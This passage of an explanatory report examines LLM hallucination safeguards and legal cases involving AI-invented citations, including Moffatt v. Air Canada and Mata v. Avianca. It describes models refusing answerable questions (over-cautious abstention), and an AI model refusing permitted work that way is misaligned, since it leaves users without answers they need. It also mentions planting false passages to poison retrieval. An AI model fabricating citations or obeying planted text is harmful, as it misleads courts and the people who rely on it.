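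Removing claims can also make a true answer misleading. If the claim about deductions for damage scores 0.7, the method deletes it, and the tenant reads only that the landlord must return the deposit within 21 days. An empty answer also satisfies the guarantee, so a vendor should report how much text the method removes as well as the error rate.

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) offers a different guarantee, that a set of candidate answers contains at least one correct answer. A tenant could still be left not knowing her deadline if the set contained "14 days", "21 days" and "30 days", even though one of them was correct.

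### An instruction and a gate together

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined an instruction to abstain with a gate that blocks poorly supported answers. The gate uses three measures, each between 0 and 1. *A* is the agreement among three answers to the same question, *P* is how similar the answers stay when the question is reworded, and *C* is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text:

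> support deficit = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*) / 3

The gate blocks any answer with a deficit above 0.55. The combined system abstains if the model declines or the gate blocks the answer.

Hintsanen tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions, ten of each of five kinds. Only one kind had enough context for an answer. The other four had missing text, conflicting text, text merely related to the question, or pressure to answer confidently. The table shows the share of all 50 questions that each model either answered wrongly or answered when it should have abstained.

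| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The gate added nothing to the instruction for the two stronger models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it prevented one more error in 50 questions. The combined system needs about 22 model calls per question, so the instruction alone is the better choice on this evidence.

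The gate did worst when two sources disagreed. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini usually chose one source and repeated its answer consistently, so all three measures looked good. A wrong answer from memory could pass for the same reason. For example, "The landlord shall return the deposit within 30 days" shares every word except "30" with a clause that gives 21 days.

A second test used 100 questions with no supporting text and counted any answer as an error. GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on 62 with the instruction and on all 100 with the gate. The gate's success here is partly due to its formula. *C* is always zero without a text, so an answer can pass only if *A* and *P* add up to at least 1.35 out of 2.

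With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each refused to answer one of the ten answerable questions. Hintsanen reports this as a 10% rate of over-cautious abstention, but one refusal in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%.

### The price of refusing and deferring

Whether a safeguard prevents enough false answers to justify its needless refusals depends on how often the documents are silent. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, of which the documents answer 900. Without a safeguard, the model invents answers to 25% of the other 100, about the median rate in Roig's tests. A safeguard that stops all of these but refuses 10% of answerable questions prevents 25 false answers and loses 90 useful ones. This is worthwhile only if a false answer does more than 3.6 times as much harm as a needless refusal. If the documents are silent on half the questions, the same safeguard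 prevents 125 false answers and loses 50 useful ones.

A law firm might accept that tradeoff, but a company's help desk might not, because employees who are repeatedly told "I can't answer that" may go back to a general chatbot. The wording of a refusal also matters. "I could not find this in your lease" prompts the tenant to check the document, but "your lease does not provide for interest" is false if the lease does provide for it.

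A model that defers to the text will also repeat its errors. Suppose a legislature has shortened the deadline for returning deposits from 21 days to 14, but the system retrieves the old statute. A recently trained model may have learned the new deadline, but context-aware decoding would push its answer back toward the old one. Someone could also exploit this deference by planting a false passage where the system will find it.

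Ye and colleagues try to limit this risk by giving the model signals about whether the text fits the question, agrees with known facts, and covers something the model could answer by itself. With their method, misleading passages overrode the model's answer 29.3 percentage points less often than with prompting alone. This would help with a planted web page, but it could also lead a model to reject a genuine contract term because the term is unusual.

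A developer can avoid much of this conflict by establishing which text governs before the model answers. The user can supply the file for a signed contract, and the system can check a statute's version and date against an official source. It is then much safer to instruct the model to use only the document, because the model no longer has to assess whether the document is reliable.

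## What happens when people rely on an unsupported answer?

No safeguard catches every unsupported answer, so some reach people who act on them. Who is responsible for the mistake depends largely on whose chatbot gave the answer and who repeated it. A company may have to compensate a customer if its chatbot misstates the company's terms. A lawyer who copies a chatbot's answer into a court filing is personally responsible for it.

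### When a company's chatbot misstates its terms

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said that the airline had reduced fares for bereaved travelers and that a customer who had "already travelled" could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's policy page, which contradicted the chatbot by ruling out claims after the trip.

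Moffatt bought tickets in both directions and applied for the lower fare on November 17. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*; Rivers, 2024). Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it had carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, that they had reasonably relied on the statement, and that they had lost money as a result.

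Air Canada made three arguments, and Rivers rejected them all.

| Air Canada's argument | Rivers's answer |
|---|---|
| It is not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. | The chatbot is part of the airline's website, and the airline is responsible for everything on it. |
| Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the policy page. | Customers had no reason to trust that page more than the chatbot, and should not have to check one part of the site against another. |
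| The airline's tariff, which sets its contract terms, protects it. | Air Canada did not supply the relevant part of the tariff, so it did not prove this defense. |

Rivers called the first argument "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The third failed because Air Canada had made a claim about a binding document without producing it.

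Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02, which included $650.88 in damages, plus interest and tribunal fees. The damages were meant to cover the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. (The decision has two arithmetic slips of $10 each, both at Moffatt's expense. Its own figures give damages of $670.88.)

The decision has limited weight as precedent. The law firm Lerners notes that the tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000. In an email to other private-law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considered it an incremental development of the law on automated tools. Air Canada gave no evidence of how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT,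 so the answer may have come from an older, scripted system. This makes little difference to the reasoning, because the tribunal treated the chatbot like any other part of the website.

Moffatt won partly because it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot. A prominent warning to check the policy page might have weakened the claim, although Rivers clearly disliked the idea that customers should double-check a company's website. The claim also depended on Air Canada having made the statement. If Moffatt had asked an unrelated chatbot about Air Canada's fares and received the same answer, the airline would not have misrepresented anything, and Moffatt would probably have had to bear the loss.

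The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Willison (2026) quotes, defends this kind of liability. He argues that a company would be liable for mistakes made by people it hired to write summaries, so excusing the same mistakes by AI would give companies another reason to replace people with it. The argument is especially strong for a company's own policies, because the company wrote them and can test its chatbot against them more easily than any customer can.

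New York City's chatbot for business owners misstated the law rather than the city's own terms, which is a harder problem to fix. In March 2024, The Markup found that the chatbot told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers and told employers they could take a share of workers' tips, both of which are generally illegal in the city. An airline can honor a fare that its chatbot promised by mistake, but a chatbot's answer can't change what landlords owe their tenants or employers owe their workers. A business that followed the advice could therefore have harmed other people and been liable to them.

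### Invented cases in court filings

The best-known court case about hallucinations is still *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, reports that the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned these decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

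In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He punished them both for the original error and for their decision to "double down" on it. Six weeks earlier, an Australian appeal court had found that a man representing himself had also cited fictitious authorities, possibly with help from a program like ChatGPT.

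In June 2025, England's High Court considered two such cases together in *Ayinde*. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, 18 of 45 cited authorities were invented, and a solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that others who failed to check AI research against authoritative sources could face contempt proceedings.

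A year later, in *Withers v. Aberdeen*, a dispute over a lawyer's unpaid fees, a federal judge in Mississippi found invented cases in both sides' briefs. Embry (2026), in *A Pox On Everyone's House*, explains that out-of-state lawyers wrote the briefs, local lawyers signed and filed them, and none of them checked the citations. One of the out-of-state lawyers told the court that she had not known AI could hallucinate, but she had cited invented cases in other courts even after the judge found the ones in this case. The lawyer who wrote the other side's brief worked at a firm that required lawyers to verify every citation. She first told the judge that her research tool did not cover Mississippi, then that it did.

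Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case, imposed $8,000 in fines, and barred two of them from practicing in that federal district for two years, according to Mealey's *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026). She was stricter than Castel about what counts as bad faith. He had stressed what the lawyers in his case did after others questioned the citations, while she held that "relying on AI output without verification alone supports a finding" of bad faith.

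The local lawyers' part is a warning for any firm that divides the work. Each side had two people who could have looked up the cases, and neither did. Aycock warned in her order of the risk of "serving as a rubber-stamp" (quoted in 404 Media's *Judge learns lawyers on both sides of case used AI, cancels trial*).

Some fabrications are harder to check than a made-up case citation. KANW (2026) reported that the New Mexico Supreme Court had held a lawyer in contempt for using AI to file a brief with fabricated witnesses and testimony. Searching published decisions won't show that a witness never testified, so someone has to compare the brief with the trial record, which may run to thousands of pages.

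### Errors by prosecutors, police and judges

People with public authority have made the same mistakes. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an invented case to the High Court. According to the report, quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the case came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search, so the prosecutor may not have intended to use AI.

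A police officer investigating a serious assault gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother in the case and asked for a victim statement that would achieve "the highest sentence". The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but condemned the method, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Even a model that follows instructions perfectly may depart from the transcript when it is told to write a persuasive text rather than a faithful one.

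Errors in a court's own orders are more serious, because an order is itself a binding document. In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, vacated a Mississippi judge's injunction against a state law restricting diversity programs in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that the judge's orders cited fabricated parties, invented quotations and a nonexistent case. The appeals court gave the case to another judge because of what it called "extraordinarily grave errors" (quoted in Law360's *'Grave Errors'*).

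### What an invented citation costs

In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Damien Charlotin, who maintains the database, explains that some lawyers who file false citations still win because they were right on the merits. AFP also describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion.

Clients can still suffer for what their lawyers did. In the Mississippi case, both clients lost their legal teams even though the judge accused neither of wrongdoing, according to Mississippi Free Press' *AI hallucinations prompt Mississippi judge to boot all lawyers from case* (2026). People without a lawyer bear the penalty themselves. In an early case from Maine, the court dismissed a self-represented person's complaint and made them pay the other side's costs.

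The other side and the court also waste time searching for cases that don't exist. Judge Linda Kevins of New York, quoted by AFP, added that invented opinions may harm the reputation of the judges named as their authors.

### What the case counts show

Charlotin's database is the most widely used count of these cases. It had 206 entries in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 1,455 by May 17, 2026. The vendor Vaquill AI (2026) reported 2,184 in October, 1,492 of them from the United States. The total was 2,334 by November 23, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

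The pace of new cases seems to have slowed. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. If he is right, these figures understate the improvement, because more lawyers now use AI. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates had used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

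The decline is less certain because some cases are added to the database late. Between May 17 and November 23, the database grew by 879 cases. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, the quarterly figures put only about 700 cases in that period, so many of the additions were probably earlier decisions that Charlotin found late. The totals for recent quarters may also rise as more decisions are found. Liu and colleagues, whose collection includes Charlotin's data, reported earlier in 2026 that such filings were still increasing.

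These numbers can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. A case enters the database only if someone notices the problem, a court discusses it, and Charlotin finds the decision. The total of 1,492 decisions over more than three years is therefore not evidence that the problem is rare, even though American state courts alone receive about 20 million civil cases a year. In 2025, Charlotin told reporters that he suspected there were "many, many, many more". The count is also weighted toward countries that publish their decisions, and toward invented cases, which are easier to spot than real cases that do not support the claim.

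A count of incidents can't establish which models are worst either. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that most entries did not identify a model, and a frequently named model may simply have more users.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 hallucinated citations. A similar audit of court filings would give a better measure of the problem there. Researchers could check every citation in a random sample, including filings that no judge has questioned. In the United States, fees for access to federal court records would make this expensive.

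Deciding whether to count a case as an AI incident can be difficult. In December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal. The lawyer denied using generative AI for that part of the brief, and the court did not determine where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a commercial tracker still listed the case as an AI incident. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but put the case in a category that the judgment did not support, which is much the same error as a misgrounded citation.

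Lee handles this uncertainty better in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). He says that his British collection mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases, and warns that inclusion does not establish that anyone used AI. He classifies 64% of the entries under people without lawyers and 18% under lawyers and law firms. People without lawyers may also file a large share of the documents, so these figures do not show that they make more mistakes per filing.

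### The duty to check

Lawyers had to check their sources long before ChatGPT. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it, so Castel wrote in *Mata* that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Judges can also punish bad faith under a court's inherent powers, and professional bodies can discipline lawyers for incompetence or for misleading a court. In *Russell v. Mells*, which Charlotin also lists, a Florida appeals court referred a lawyer to the state bar in December 2025 over invented and misrepresented cases.

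Some courts have added rules for AI, such as requiring people to disclose that they used it. Disclosure alerts the judge to a possible problem but does not make anyone check the citations. It also depends on people knowing that they used AI. The English prosecutor whose invented case came from a search page might not have realized there was anything to disclose, and the Nebraska lawyer would presumably have disclosed nothing.

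A rule that requires checking avoids both problems. In 2026, Florida amended its court rules to require filers to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The Nebraska court similarly held that the existing duty applies whether or not a lawyer uses AI. It removed the false citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel.

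This approach is simpler to enforce because the court only has to establish that a citation is false, not how it was produced. However, a lawyer who confirms that each case exists still has to check that it supports the point it is cited for, which is harder.

New Mexico is preparing separate guidelines for lawyers, court staff and people who represent themselves. This makes sense because these groups have very different means of checking an answer.

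### People without lawyers

Lou and Shin (2026) report in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that about three quarters of civil cases in US state courts involve at least one person without a lawyer. In New York eviction cases in 2013, 98% of tenants had no lawyer.

People who don't know which facts a lawyer would mention may get worse answers. A lodger who asks about a deposit may not think to add that the landlord lives in the same house. A lawyer would ask about the living arrangements before looking up the deadline. Lou and Shin cite a study in which models instead filled in missing details without saying so and went on to answer 41.1% of the time.

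Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks don't reveal this problem because their questions already present the relevant facts in a sensible order. To illustrate the problem, they added typing errors to 100 multiple-choice law questions and, in a separate test, surrounded the questions with sentences about beautiful scenery. Three small OpenAI models generally became less accurate. This is weak evidence about real users because the models were already dated and the typing errors came every two to four words, far more often than most people make them. But the scenery was probably easier to ignore than the irrelevant details of a real dispute.

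People without lawyers are also less able to catch a wrong answer. Many don't know that AI can invent cases. Those who do may not subscribe to a legal database, and Liu and colleagues cite charges of up to $100 per search. A tribunal in Canada could reasonably tell a self-represented person that checking takes only "a simple search on CanLII", the country's free database, but an American judge can't assume that checking is so easy.

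The case for AI is still strong, because most of these people have no lawyer and would get no help without a chatbot. A tenant who would otherwise ignore an eviction notice may be better off with an answer that is right nine times out of ten, as long as it gets her to court on time. Liu and colleagues quote courts recognizing that people without lawyers may gain the most from AI.

This argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. A chatbot that explains what an eviction notice means, or turns a tenant's story into clear paragraphs, can help without citing cases. The risk rises when it supplies legal authorities that the tenant can't check. Harsh penalties could deter people from both uses. Liu and colleagues warn that self-represented people may give up AI altogether if courts keep increasing sanctions without improving access to the law. They recommend free access to court decisions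 and practical guidance on checking citations.

Unsupported answers also burden opposing parties, who have to respond to long filings that AI has made easier to write. A landlord with one rental unit may have to pay a lawyer to look for cases that a tenant's chatbot invented, even if the tenant acted in good faith. Courts therefore can't simply excuse self-represented people from checking what they file, but for a first mistake, a warning and a chance to correct the filing seem fairer than dismissal.

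### When is checking worth the effort?

The best experiment on people working with these tools is a randomized trial that Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues published in 2025. Law students completed six legal tasks using a retrieval tool (Vincent AI), an early OpenAI reasoning model (o1-preview), or no AI. Both tools made the students more productive on most tasks. The reasoning model deepened their analysis but introduced some hallucinations. Students using the retrieval tool produced about as many hallucinations as those without AI.

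That is encouraging for retrieval, though o1-preview is now several generations old and students are not practicing lawyers. A law firm also needs to know whether the time saved is more than the time needed to check the result. The tool saves time overall only if:

> time to do the work without AI − time to do it with AI > number of citations × time to check each one

Suppose a lawyer takes six hours to write a brief without AI, including reading the cases. With AI, the draft takes one hour, but the lawyer still has to read the cases afterward, and checking each citation properly takes 12 minutes. With 15 citations, checking takes three hours, so the tool saves two hours overall. With 30 citations, checking takes six hours and the lawyer loses an hour. These numbers are invented, but they show how a tool that adds extra citations can take more time than it saves.

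Checking only some of a brief's citations reduces risk less than it might seem to. At the fabrication rate Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, a brief with 15 citations has a 64% chance of containing at least one invented case. A lawyer who checks ten of them still has a 29% chance of missing at least one invented case among the other five.

A small fine may not be enough to make a careless lawyer check. Suppose the three hours of checking are worth $900, and someone notices the invented case in one out of five briefs that contain one. The chance of a fine is then about 13%. With a fine of $5,000, as in *Mata*, the expected cost is about $640, less than the cost of checking. A two-year ban, a referral to a disciplinary body, or damage to the lawyer's reputation changes the calculation. This may be why some judges have concluded that lighter penalties do not deter lawyers.

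The calculation also leaves out the burden on everyone else. If a lawyer skips the check, the work passes to the other side, then to court clerks and judges, who may each have to search for the same invented case. The person who wrote the filing can usually check it with the least effort, since they know what each source is supposed to prove.

Checking an answer about a single document can take almost no time. A tenant with her lease open can read the clause the chatbot cites in less than a minute. But if the chatbot answers that the lease does not mention interest, she has to read the whole lease to be sure, and the chatbot has saved her very little time.
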